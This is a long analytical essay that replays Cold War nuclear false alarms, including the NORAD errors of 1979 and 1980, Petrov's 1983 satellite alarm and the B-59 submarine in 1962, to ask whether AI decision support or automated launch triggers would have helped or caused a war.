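AI decision support at the Pentagon would probably have worked from the same messages as the duty officer. Whether it could have detected the June error would have depended on how much of the available data it received. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers disbelieved the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and displays at different command posts showed different things. A system connected only to the Pentagon's display would have had only the second clue. It might still have flagged that 220 missiles had landed without any report of an explosion.

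The crude old display may have helped the officers, because they could see the count jump from 2 to 200 and then disappear. The sophisticated assessment screen that Podvig imagines might have reduced this to a summary, such as a submarine attack followed by a large ICBM attack. That summary would have hidden the evidence of a fault, and the officers would have had less reason to doubt it.

The November 1979 false warning would have been harder for a machine of this kind. The false missiles came from a simulation of a Soviet attack, and an attack classifier would have been trained on simulations too, so the test data could have matched its training data almost perfectly. Without separate access to the sensors, it might have classified the false attack as real with more confidence than the staff did.

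An AI adviser could have been most useful late in the alarm of 3 June. NORAD assessed the data as false at 02:40, but the conference lasted until 02:57. If the adviser had received all the command posts' messages, it could have recommended ending the conference at 02:40 and prevented the escalation at 02:49. That would have saved up to 17 minutes, far more than faster detection could. But its designers would have had to give it that option. Podvig suggests that the officers' checklist needed an entry for "I don't trust this thing", and software that simply followed the existing checklist would have lacked that entry too.

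AI would also have needed regular testing and updates. The 1979 alarm happened because NORAD tested software on its live system, so adding AI without a separate test facility could have created more opportunities for the same accident.

### An alarm that sounds itself

An automated response triggered by the number of missiles on Strategic Air Command's display would have made matters worse. On 3 June, it could have sent out the crews within 18 seconds, when the count reached 200, while the human controller took about two minutes. It could also have sounded the alarm on 28 May, when people saw 2,020 missiles on the display for six seconds and did nothing. If the same trigger had controlled American missiles, those six seconds might have been enough to launch them, unless the designers had required the reading to last longer.

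The result is reversed if the system needs both a warning message and a matching sensor detection before it acts. Such a system would not have acted in any of the four incidents. It could have been safer on 3 June than the human controller, who was following an instruction to act on the message alone. But the trigger is a matter of procedure, and the officers who wrote the controller's instructions would probably have helped choose it.

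### Did the technology matter?

This episode led Podvig to suspect that technology matters less than design and assumptions, and to conclude that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The operators could see from the direct readings that there was no attack, but they still gave great weight to random numbers on a screen. Podvig attributes this to the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which shaped both the checklists and the officers' idea of sound judgement.

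The events of 6 June provide a rough test, because the same fault struck the same command posts as on 3 June. The Pentagon's conference ended 4 minutes after the first false display, compared with 32 minutes three days earlier. The only technical fix, software meant to catch a repeat, had failed. But the command posts had kept a telephone line open between them since the first alarm, and their staff now knew that the system could display missiles that did not exist. This supports Podvig, although some of the operators may also have known that NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, which would have made the alarm easier to dismiss.

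Strategic Air Command's response on 6 June supports his argument even more strongly. It sent its crews out again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. A controller who has to sound the alarm whenever missiles appear on the screen is only formally in the loop, because he does what an automated system would do, but more slowly.

The distinction between technology and design is less clear in the repairs. NORAD changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. These changes were technical, and they dealt with this fault better than any new checklist could have. But the wider problem continued, and in 1985 GAO found that the system was still reporting false events and that the command posts' computers still did not process data identically.

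People also did better than Podvig's conclusion suggests, reaching the right answer within minutes every time. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators are more convincing on the risk of a launch, because the alarms never got beyond precautions that officers could reverse. GAO has a point about diplomacy, since the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm.

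But the warnings were easy to dismiss, because the sensors had detected nothing and there was no acute crisis to make an attack seem likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the result could have been more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. The launches of March 1980 show that this was possible. If they had coincided with the chip failure, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the displays showed hundreds, and officers could not have used a lack of detections to dismiss the warning. They would have had to work out quickly that the satellites had detected four missiles and not 200, and a good classifier with its own connection to the satellites could have shown them this.

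## Would an algorithm have started a war on 26 September 1983?

In the worst American false alarms, the sensors had detected nothing and the errors arose in the computers behind them. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite did detect something, and a computer classified it as an American attack. People usually describe the incident as a triumph of human judgement over a machine. Replaying it with AI is unusual because an algorithm was already part of the warning system and had misclassified what the satellite detected.

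### The night at Serpukhov-15

Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. He described the night to David Hoffman for The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). Shortly after midnight, alarms went off and a panel flashed the word "Start". The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then another, and eventually five Minuteman ICBMs. Petrov said that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he decided that it was false.

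By then the alarm had already gone past him to the General Staff, the top of the military command. A report of a single launch did not normally go straight there, but this time so many reports came in so quickly that the system sent the alert automatically. Buchanan and Imbrie write in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from their book on AI and war, that the computer gave the attack its highest level of confidence. Podvig writes on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, that the satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made the assessment.

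Petrov's superiors probably knew about the alarm before he had made up his mind, although some accounts say he kept it from them. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) infer in *False alarm, nuclear danger* from his story that the General Staff was calling him for more information. Petrov added a second assessment, which contradicted the computer's.

He gave Hoffman several reasons for it. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and "you can do little damage with just five missiles". He had worked on the satellite system since the 1970s and thought the authorities had rushed it into service. Soviet ground radars showed no missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that he checked for visual confirmation of the launches. Small telescopes on the satellites gave operators a separate view. *The feat of lieutenant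 colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, 2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that his interviews conflict on this point. In some he said he was forbidden to use what these operators saw, and in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30. The radars therefore could not have detected real missiles for roughly the first 15 minutes, and Petrov decided in under five. His distrust of the new satellite system was better founded. It had entered full service only the year before, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that warning systems have tended to raise more false alarms when new.

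According to Buchanan and Imbrie, Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50%, and he knew the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when no missile had landed.

### How sunlight became five missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, or "eye". American warning satellites looked straight down, but Oko's looked at the Earth's edge, so that a rising missile would stand out against the black of space. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this should have reduced false alarms, because light reflected from clouds or snow at such a low angle passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it before it reaches the satellite.

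To get this view of the American missile fields, the satellites flew in elongated orbits that took them high above northern Europe. Each could watch the fields for only about six hours a day. On 26 September, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was watching them. According to Forden and colleagues, a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed directly at the sun when the alarm sounded. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds in that position could reflect sunlight towards the satellite, with little air above them to weaken it. As more clouds reflected the light, the system reported more launches.

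This is a reconstruction, and it describes the clouds over Malmstrom as a guess. But Hoffman's sources, including Petrov, also blamed sunlight reflected from cloud tops. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections properly.

Podvig explains that the designers planned for several satellites to watch the same area at once, largely so that the sun could not blind all of them. By mid-1982, enough were in orbit to do this for most of the day. It is unclear whether a second satellite was watching Montana when the alarm sounded. If one was, a rule requiring two satellites to agree might have prevented the incident without any AI.

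### Who else would have had to be wrong?

How much an AI could have changed depends on what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Podvig's working paper describes the Soviet launch procedure, as far as it is known:

1. The warning system raises an alarm and indicates its scale, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Higher command centres may have to confirm it, although some alarms may go to the General Staff automatically.
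2. The General Staff's duty officer validates the alarm and sets up a conference call with the leadership, probably including the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command opens the channels for one. Because it is not a launch order, leaders might give it fairly readily.
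4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch. They might choose not to, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

On this account, a false alarm could have led to the preliminary command, but everyone would then have waited for explosions that never came. Podvig counts at least three levels of command above Petrov's and is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake.

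Bruce Blair thought the danger was much greater. He believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only minutes to decide. He thought that by 1983 the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to respond very quickly, and he called the incident the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of KGB foreign counter-intelligence, feared that the leaders might have decided to attack first. Petrov told BBC News that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had reported a strike.

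Podvig has the better argument about what Soviet forces were designed to do. Their planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles and still retaliate. According to one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers were expected to survive an attack, and these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed this had less reason to fire early. Launching on warning would also have been extremely risky, because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to confirm an attack in good time.

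But Podvig also writes that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. One such history dates the alarm to July 1983, probably by mistake. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed leaders to launch on sensor data alone. Waiting for explosions was therefore a policy that frightened leaders could have abandoned. Blair's case rests mainly on that possibility, and a description of the procedure cannot rule it out.

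PIR Center plays the danger down further. It quotes Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who says that Oko was still being tested and was not connected to the decision on retaliation. His claim is hard to reconcile with Podvig's history, in which the system began combat duty in 1982, or with the automatic alert that Petrov described. PIR Center's own description of the next step, in which the main warning centre checked an alarm against other sensors, fits Podvig's account better.

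In the replay, the most likely harm from a worse machine is a longer alarm or a mistaken preliminary command. Such a command would have been serious, because it would have left Soviet missiles able to receive a launch order in one of the tensest months of the Cold War. For a launch, several more people would have had to make mistakes, and the leadership would probably have had to ignore its own procedure.

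### Would a modern classifier have recognised the sun?

If Soviet engineers had replaced Oko's software in the summer of 1983 with a modern image classifier trained on everything the satellites had recorded, the classifier would have had some real launches to learn from. Podvig thinks that until early 1981 the satellites flew further west, where they could watch American test missiles leaving Vandenberg Air Force Base in California under almost the same viewing conditions.

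The classifier would have had much less data on the sky over the missile fields. The satellites had been watching the fields for only about two and a half years, and at first they often broke down. Eleven of the first 31 blew up because they carried explosives that went off if they lost contact with the ground. Forden suggests that September 1983 may have been the first time since the system became operational that the sun, a satellite and the fields had lined up in this way. If so, the training data would have contained no examples of this reflection. Image classifiers can be confidently wrong about things unlike their training data, and this one might well have classified a small, very bright infrared spot at the edge of the Earth as a rocket.

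A classifier built today would probably do better, since Russia has collected decades of data on such natural effects. But part of that knowledge came from the 1983 alarm, so using it would spoil the replay. A current language model would have an even greater advantage, because its training data probably includes accounts of Petrov.

Software could have caught the error without AI if an engineer had thought to use what was already known about the sun and the satellites. Their positions are predictable, so a program could have calculated when they would line up with the missile fields and flagged bright spots at those times as suspect. Soviet designers rewrote their filtering program soon after the alarm. Modern software might also have tracked each spot over several minutes, because a rocket climbs and its engines burn out, while a reflection changes with the angle of the sun and the movement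 of the clouds. It is unclear whether Oko's images were good enough for this.

A second sensor would have helped more than a better classifier, but not immediately. Soviet engineers had built over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and should have detected American launches almost at once. Podvig says the radars never worked well enough to play a significant role. So for roughly the first 15 minutes, an AI that combined all the Soviet sensors would have had little data except from the satellites. The operators' visual channel was only a partial check, because its telescopes viewed the same clouds from the same angle.

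After that, the ordinary radars should have detected any real missiles, with up to 15 minutes left before impact. That was too late for Petrov but not for the General Staff. Petrov had estimated the chance of an attack at 50%, and in the earlier example, that chance fell to about 1% when an independent detector found nothing. The most useful output in the first few minutes would therefore have been something like "uncertain, wait for the radars", with the time by which they should detect something. A classifier limited to "attack" or "no attack" could not have given that output.

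With AI early warning, the result would have depended mainly on whether the system's designers had anticipated the reflected sunlight. If they had not, the system would probably have repeated the false alarm, perhaps with a more convincing display. Whether Petrov would have distrusted a machine with a better reputation is a separate question.

### Were five missiles too few, or just enough?

Petrov's most famous reason for judging the alarm false was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. An AI could have used the same reasoning, and Bayes' theorem shows how much its conclusion would have depended on what its designers believed about American plans.

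This example starts from Petrov's 50% probability of an attack and assumes that half of all false alarms show only a few missiles. If 1% of real attacks would begin with so few, a report of five missiles reduces the probability to about 2%. If 10% would, it falls to about 17%. If the designers thought that half of all American attacks would open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, the probability would stay at 50%. These percentages are invented, but the designers would also have had to guess, because there were no American attacks to learn from.

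Brookings suggests that an AI-directed control centre, or a different officer, would likely have taken the five missiles for a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership. Soviet leaders certainly feared such a strike, but five ICBMs from Montana would have been a poor choice for one. They would have needed close to half an hour to arrive, and the satellites would have been expected to detect them at launch. The Pershing II missiles that worried Soviet leaders would have arrived much sooner, but the first did not arrive in West Germany until December 1983. An AI that had information about flight times could have used it to reject the decapitation interpretation.

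More knowledge could also have led the machine to rate an attack as more likely. Oko was not designed to detect submarine-launched missiles, because its planners did not think those missiles threatened the Soviet missile force enough to justify the effort. So the five missiles could in principle have been the visible part of a larger attack. This possibility would have weakened Petrov's best argument. He does not seem to have mentioned it in his interview with Hoffman, but a well-informed adviser might have raised it.

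Brookings also assumes that Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation against any incoming attack, so an AI trained on it would have favoured launching. If Podvig is right, the doctrine was to prepare to retaliate but wait for explosions before launching, and an AI trained on it would have advised the General Staff to do the same. It might have recommended a preliminary command too early, but recommending a launch before any explosions would have contradicted its training.

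AI decision support could have been useful at the General Staff, where the automatic alarm and Petrov's phone call presumably both ended up. A good system would have presented them together, pointed out that the radars would soon confirm or refute the alarm, and advised waiting. A bad one might have accepted only data in a fixed format, and so counted the five launches the computer reported but ignored Petrov's call. It might also have treated the political situation as evidence of an attack. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before, and Andropov had ordered spies around the world to look for American preparations.

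An AI that dismissed the alarm for Petrov's reason, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, could also have been dangerous. The number of missiles on his screen depended on how many clouds reflected sunlight. Forden suggests that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. Podvig would disagree about the firing, but Petrov's argument would certainly have failed. If the AI had dismissed the alarm without reporting a fault, the fault could have remained until a day when more clouds reflected sunlight.

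The real alarm embarrassed the authorities enough to prevent that. According to one Russian account, the minister of defence had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. In 1984 the Soviet Union put a warning satellite into geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator. Forden and colleagues see this as a response to the alarm, since it gave the system a second viewing angle. Podvig's history describes it more generally as a backup that made the network more reliable.

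### Would Perimeter have fired?

The Soviet system closest to an automated response was Perimeter, the "dead hand". It was built around command missiles that could transmit launch orders directly to the silos if an attack had destroyed the normal links. According to Buchanan and Imbrie, the Soviet Union deployed it within two years after Petrov's alarm, so it probably played no part in the events of September 1983.

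Accounts of the system's launch conditions largely agree. In Buchanan and Imbrie's version, the system first looked for signs of a nuclear attack, such as seismic shocks and bursts of radiation. If it found them, it tested its connections to the General Staff. If those links were dead, the decision passed to a junior officer in a bunker. Podvig adds that the leadership must already have sent the preliminary command before any of this. He also writes that outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew in the reserve command post had.

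Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic version in the 1980s. They considered switching it on during a period of threat and telling the Americans, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Documents from the time show that the idea did not have enough support, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated this way.

Even the fully automatic version of Perimeter would not have fired on 26 September. No one had sent the preliminary command, there had been no explosions, and the General Staff could still be reached. If the leaders had believed the alarm and sent the command, the other two conditions would still not have been met. Perimeter was therefore much better protected against this kind of false alarm than a system that acted on satellite warnings.

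A machine that launched missiles whenever Oko reported an attack would have started a war that night, and nobody could have stopped it. With a threshold of, say, 50 missiles, it would not have launched, but whether a false alarm reached that threshold would have depended on the weather in Montana. Requiring radar confirmation would have been far safer. As in the American cases, the result depends more on the condition set for launching than on how intelligent the machine is.

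### Is Putin right about any algorithm?

Putin claimed that any algorithm would have found grounds for an *otvetno-vstrechny* strike. He also argued at Valdai that people have intuition and can make unobvious decisions that sometimes prove to be the only correct ones. According to Mamrov, Putin said events could have gone very differently with AI in Petrov's place.

The real algorithm supports him on one point, since it classified the sunlight as an attack. But Oko's computer only assessed whether missiles were in the air, not whether to retaliate. Podvig uses the same Russian term for launch under attack, which in Soviet practice meant waiting for nuclear explosions. A program that followed those rules would not have ordered a strike based on the satellite data, however high the probability it assigned to the five missiles being real.

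The claim that any algorithm would have started a war is also far too broad. A short program that required radar confirmation, or ignored attacks by fewer than 50 missiles, would have reached Petrov's conclusion. He called his decision partly a guess and spoke of a feeling in his gut, so intuition may well have been decisive. But an engineer could have programmed each of the reasons he gave in advance. Petrov's advantage was that he could use those reasons even though nobody had programmed them.

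Putin's milder statement, that things could have gone very differently, is easier to defend. If an AI in Petrov's place had repeated the computer's warning, the General Staff would not have received the one report that the alarm was false. The officers above would then have had to find the mistake themselves, and they probably would have.

His warning may fit present-day Russia better than the Soviet Union. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against the country or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the doctrine may be partly a way to keep opponents uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. If it has changed, a classifier's mistake could now lead to a launch without Russia first waiting for explosions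 to confirm an attack.

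## Would AI have made a difference aboard the submarine B-59?

On 27 October 1962, the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had a nuclear torpedo on board and no contact with Moscow. Petrov, by contrast, had a telephone line to his superiors, and several levels of command stood between his report and a missile launch. Nobody seems to have published a replay of the B-59 incident with an AI aboard, so the one here is original, untested reasoning from the testimony and naval records.

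### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia on 1 October to set up a base in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

*Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) traces the hunt for B-59 from Russian recollections and American naval records. A patrol aircraft sighted the submarine southwest of Bermuda on 25 October. Early on the 27th, another aircraft found it again with sonobuoys (floating listening devices), and helicopters and three destroyers later joined in. A diesel submarine needs air to run its engines, so it relies on batteries under water, and B-59's were nearly flat.

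The Americans dropped practice depth charges, about the size of hand grenades, to signal the submarine to surface and identify itself. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer Beale, said he and his shipmates also packed real hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would sink a long way before exploding beside the hull, according to a press report from October 2022.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on B-59, described conditions aboard in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Only the emergency lights worked, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. During the explosions, it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer.

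B-59 surfaced at about nine in the evening among American ships and aircraft. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov (1997) recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure where officers keep watch when the submarine is on the surface. He said the planes shone powerful searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells.

It is doubtful that the aircraft fired shells. Drent points out that the Tracker aircraft the Russians accused carried no machine guns, and that their crews' reports mention no firing. In Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Gary Slaughter, an officer on the destroyer Cony, remembers a different aircraft, a Neptune, dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs. In a similar case from the same week, Moscow protested about cannon fire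 near the ship Simferopol, and the US embassy replied that the ship's command could have mistaken photo-illuminating cartridges for gunfire, according to a telegram from the Soviet Foreign Ministry (1962). Sherwin, a historian who served in an American anti-submarine squadron, readily accepts the account of gunfire in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*. Flash cartridges seem more likely, but they would have looked much like gunfire to a man on the bridge.

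### What did the captain order?

In the popular version of the story, three officers on the submerged submarine voted on whether to fire the nuclear torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), a blog post by the analyst Michael Krepon, says they had promised each other to fire only if all three agreed. Two voted yes and Arkhipov voted no. Krepon invited readers to correct him if the memories behind the story were faulty.

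In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff when he ordered the torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov described no vote. Isachenkov's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, an Associated Press report on a Russian book that contains this account, credits Savitsky himself with controlling his temper.

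In Ryurik Ketov's account, the most dangerous moment came while B-59 was on the surface. Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told an interviewer in 2012 that Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022). A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

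Both accounts could be true. Peace News, drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, summarises the testimony of two more B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. Both agree with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order under water and then changed his mind. Leonenko also describes a second, later order on the surface. But in his version and Plokhy's, Savitsky had already reached the control room, and the signalman was stuck behind him in the conning tower. The difference matters for a replay because a captain below deck could not see what the Americans were signalling.

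None of these men witnessed the exchange on the bridge, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Slaughter could see the bridge from the Cony but could not hear what was said. He recalls that B-59 turned its torpedo tubes towards his ship after the flashes, and that he sent an apology by signal lamp. He also remembers sending over bread and cigarettes, but the Cony's log does not mention this and Drent calls it "almost certainly apocryphal".

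Savitsky had died by 1997, when Arkhipov gave his only known public account. Arkhipov was angry about a newspaper article that had revealed the story two years earlier, and he told his audience as little as he could. He said the lights had blinded everyone on the bridge and that the captain "physically could not give any orders". He mentioned an emergency dive only as a possibility. After a dive, he said, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He left out his own role, quoted the rules for conventional weapons but not for the nuclear torpedo, and used the word "nuclear" only when citing the article's headline.

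The National Security Archive treats the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. It may be, but an officer defending a dead colleague might have said the same things whether or not Savitsky gave the order. The documents do not settle the question, because the commanders' draft report of December 1962 omits the incident and the Russian records of Operation Kama, the submarine deployment, were still classified in 2022. On the evidence so far, Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, while the vote has the weakest support of the three claims.

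### Could he have fired it?

Several people and procedures besides Arkhipov could have prevented the torpedo from being fired. Sherwin therefore overstates his case when he argues that it would have been fired without Arkhipov and that the world survived by luck.

Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, who interviewed Ketov, says that two other officers had to confirm a launch order. According to Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the torpedo was not fully ready for combat, and a single officer guarded it, slept beside it and carried the only keys needed to load it. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that the captain of another of the submarines, B-130, also ordered his nuclear torpedo prepared. The officer responsible told him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain then told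 his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Burr and Blanton also report that the other captains do not believe Savitsky gave such an order.

Accounts differ on who could authorise the use of the nuclear torpedo. Drent cites a Russian account in which only the minister of defence could. But Ketov recalled that before the boats sailed, an admiral listed three cases in which captains could use it: a hole in the hull below the water, a hole above it from gunfire, or an order from Moscow. The admiral then advised the captains to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. If Ketov remembered correctly, damage to the hull would have been enough for Savitsky to believe he had permission, even without an order from Moscow.

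An accident may have been more likely than a deliberate launch. Orlov thought so, and so did Joseph Bouchard, an American naval officer who studied the crisis. Either event could have escalated, since the American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board.

### An adviser with almost no news

If the Soviet navy had installed a modern AI on B-59 just before it sailed, as decision support for the captain, the AI would have had very little information about current events. To receive messages, the submarine had to rise near the surface and put up an antenna at a fixed time, midnight in Moscow, when it was four in the afternoon and still light off Cuba. At least one captain asked for a night-time broadcast and did not get it. Sending messages was no easier, and after B-36, another of the four submarines, surfaced, its crew needed 48 attempts to get one report through to Moscow.

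Most of what the officers knew about the crisis came from American public radio. They had also received an order to open a continuous channel to Moscow, which Ketov thought could mean that combat was about to begin. A language model with the same information would have had evidence that war was possible and that contact with Moscow had stopped. A submerged submarine receives nothing from Moscow in peace or war, so the silence was almost worthless as evidence, but the model might have treated it as a sign that Moscow had been destroyed. A good adviser would have explained to the captain how little the silence meant, but could not have told him whether war had started.

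The machine would also have needed electricity and cooling. B-59 had little of either, so the machine might well have shut down before the captain lost his temper.

A system for classifying sounds is more promising, because the submarine had sonar, and its operators had counted 14 ships above them. The system would have needed to distinguish practice depth charges from real ones, which are far more powerful. Ketov wrote that someone who had been under practice charges before could still understand the situation well, while for a newcomer it was "a different matter altogether". That suggests the difference can be learned. The US Navy routinely used such charges in exercises with its own submarines and could have recorded plenty of them, but the Soviet navy would have had to train its classifier on its own explosives.

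The classifier would have done better still if it had known the American code. The US secretary of state asked his Moscow embassy to pass on the procedure in *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (Rusk, 1962). Ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps while also sending the Morse letters IDKCA by sonar, meaning "rise to surface". Submarines should then surface heading east. Software could match that pattern easily and would hardly need AI.

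It is unclear whether the captains ever received the procedure. Drent says that Moscow relayed it in its submarine broadcast on 25 October and that Savitsky had it. His source is a book by Peter Huchthausen, a former American naval officer, which Drent himself criticises for imagined dialogue and thin references. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains said in interviews that they never received it. Savitsky was dead by then, so this is not direct evidence about B-59, and the captains may have had a reason to deny receiving the procedure, since having it would have left them less excuse for panicking. Their denial still looks slightly better supported than the claim that Moscow relayed it. If the captains are right, the most valuable improvement would have been to get one short message to four submarines, which AI on board could not have done.

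Without the message, the machine would have had to interpret the explosions. The Soviet Union at some point adopted its own signal for foreign submarines in its waters, two series of three explosions, with a threat of force if the boat did not surface within ten minutes. A classifier that had only this convention to go on might have found no match, or misclassified the American charges as an ultimatum. The sailors' improvised grenades would have made the signal harder to classify. Orlov remembered one explosion so much stronger than the rest that the crew thought it was the end. A machine might also have classified it as an attack, since it did not fit the pattern of a warning.

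The best evidence that the ships above were not trying to sink B-59 was that it was undamaged. Suppose an AI started with a 50% probability, an invented figure, that they were trying to sink it. If only one real attack in 50 would leave a submarine intact after four hours of explosions, that probability would fall to about 2%. But Arkhipov described an American tactic called "hunt to exhaustion", in which ships keep a submarine down until it has to surface. The British had used a similar tactic against German submarines in the Second World War. If half of all real attacks used this tactic and left the submarine intact, the probability would fall only to about 33%. A Soviet designer who knew the tactic might reasonably have assumed half rather than one in 50, and the AI's estimate would then have been much less reassuring.

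### On the bridge

The surface incident left much less time. By Arkhipov's account, the searchlights came on one to three seconds before the firing began and temporarily blinded the people on the bridge. The light would probably have blinded a camera for a moment too, but the camera would have recovered sooner than a human eye. A program could then have detected that the flashes were off to the side and that nothing had hit the boat.

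AI could also have read the Cony's signal lamp. Computers decode Morse code easily, and a loudspeaker in the control room could have announced the apology to everyone, including a captain who had already gone below. In Leonenko's version of events, the announcement would have done what Arkhipov did by shouting down the hatch. This is the clearest case for AI on the Soviet side, although it depends on a human on the Cony having sent the apology, and a sailor with a speaking tube could have relayed the message about as well.

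Savitsky might not have listened to a machine. Arkhipov had authority because he was the brigade's chief of staff, was sharing command, and was standing in the same glare. A machine's announcement would have had none of that authority. Its advice might also have been worse than his. According to Stricker, at least some officers in the Soviet command thought the submarines should have used their weapons before letting the Americans force them to surface. If those officers had written the machine's instructions, it could have encouraged Savitsky to fire.

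### A torpedo that fires itself

An automated system that fired the torpedo when it detected explosions near the hull would have been the worst kind to have on B-59. The Americans set off explosions for hours as a harmless signal, and the system would have fired at the first one.

Adding lost contact with Moscow as a second condition would not have helped. Lost contact was useful evidence of an attack for the Soviet "dead hand", because a command centre on land normally has contact, but it is routine for a submerged submarine. B-59 experienced both explosions and lost contact when there was no war. Requiring the detection of radioactivity as well would have prevented a torpedo launch.

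Even a trigger that required a hole in the hull, as in Ketov's version of the rules, could have gone off by mistake, although it looks safer because B-59's hull was never breached. Arkhipov said that worn seals were letting water into the compartments, and a simple flood sensor could have registered a leak as battle damage. Future weapons could have the same problem. War on the Rocks lists nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing, and a drone that has lost contact has no crew to check a sensor.

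A coded lock, which American engineers call a permissive action link, would have been a much better addition than an AI adviser. It prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by a higher authority. If Moscow alone had held the code, Savitsky could not have armed the weapon, whatever he ordered. His isolation, which would have made an AI adviser nearly useless, would have made the lock more effective, because nobody could have sent him the code while he was submerged.

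Navies dislike such locks because a submarine that loses contact in a real war could never fire its locked weapons. If Soviet leaders wanted their captains to shoot back when hit, they might have given them the code before they sailed, leaving only the keys and the other officers' consent as safeguards. The lock would also have covered only one of the submarine's 22 torpedoes. The rules that Arkhipov quoted allowed conventional weapons in response to an armed attack, and sinking the Cony with a conventional torpedo on the most dangerous day of the crisis could have started a war. Even so, a lock with the code kept in Moscow would have removed the danger B-59 is famous for, a nuclear launch decided on board, and no AI system would have done so nearly as well.

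### The same night from the American side

The Americans had far more data, but they did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists them among the intelligence misses. Stricker says that once the Americans had identified the boats as the type NATO called Foxtrot, they wrongly assumed the boats carried no nuclear weapons.

AI probably could not have corrected the American analysts' assumption that the submarines carried no nuclear torpedoes. The crews had loaded the torpedoes in an isolated bay shortly before sailing. American listening posts could locate the submarines' short coded transmissions but could not read them. A model trained on earlier patrols would have made the same mistake as the analysts, since Soviet boats of this kind had not carried nuclear warheads on patrol before. The best clue was an Arctic test in October 1961, when a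 Foxtrot-class submarine fired a live nuclear torpedo. If American intelligence had known about the test, an AI that searched old reports might have warned that a nuclear torpedo was possible, but it could not have shown that B-59 carried one.

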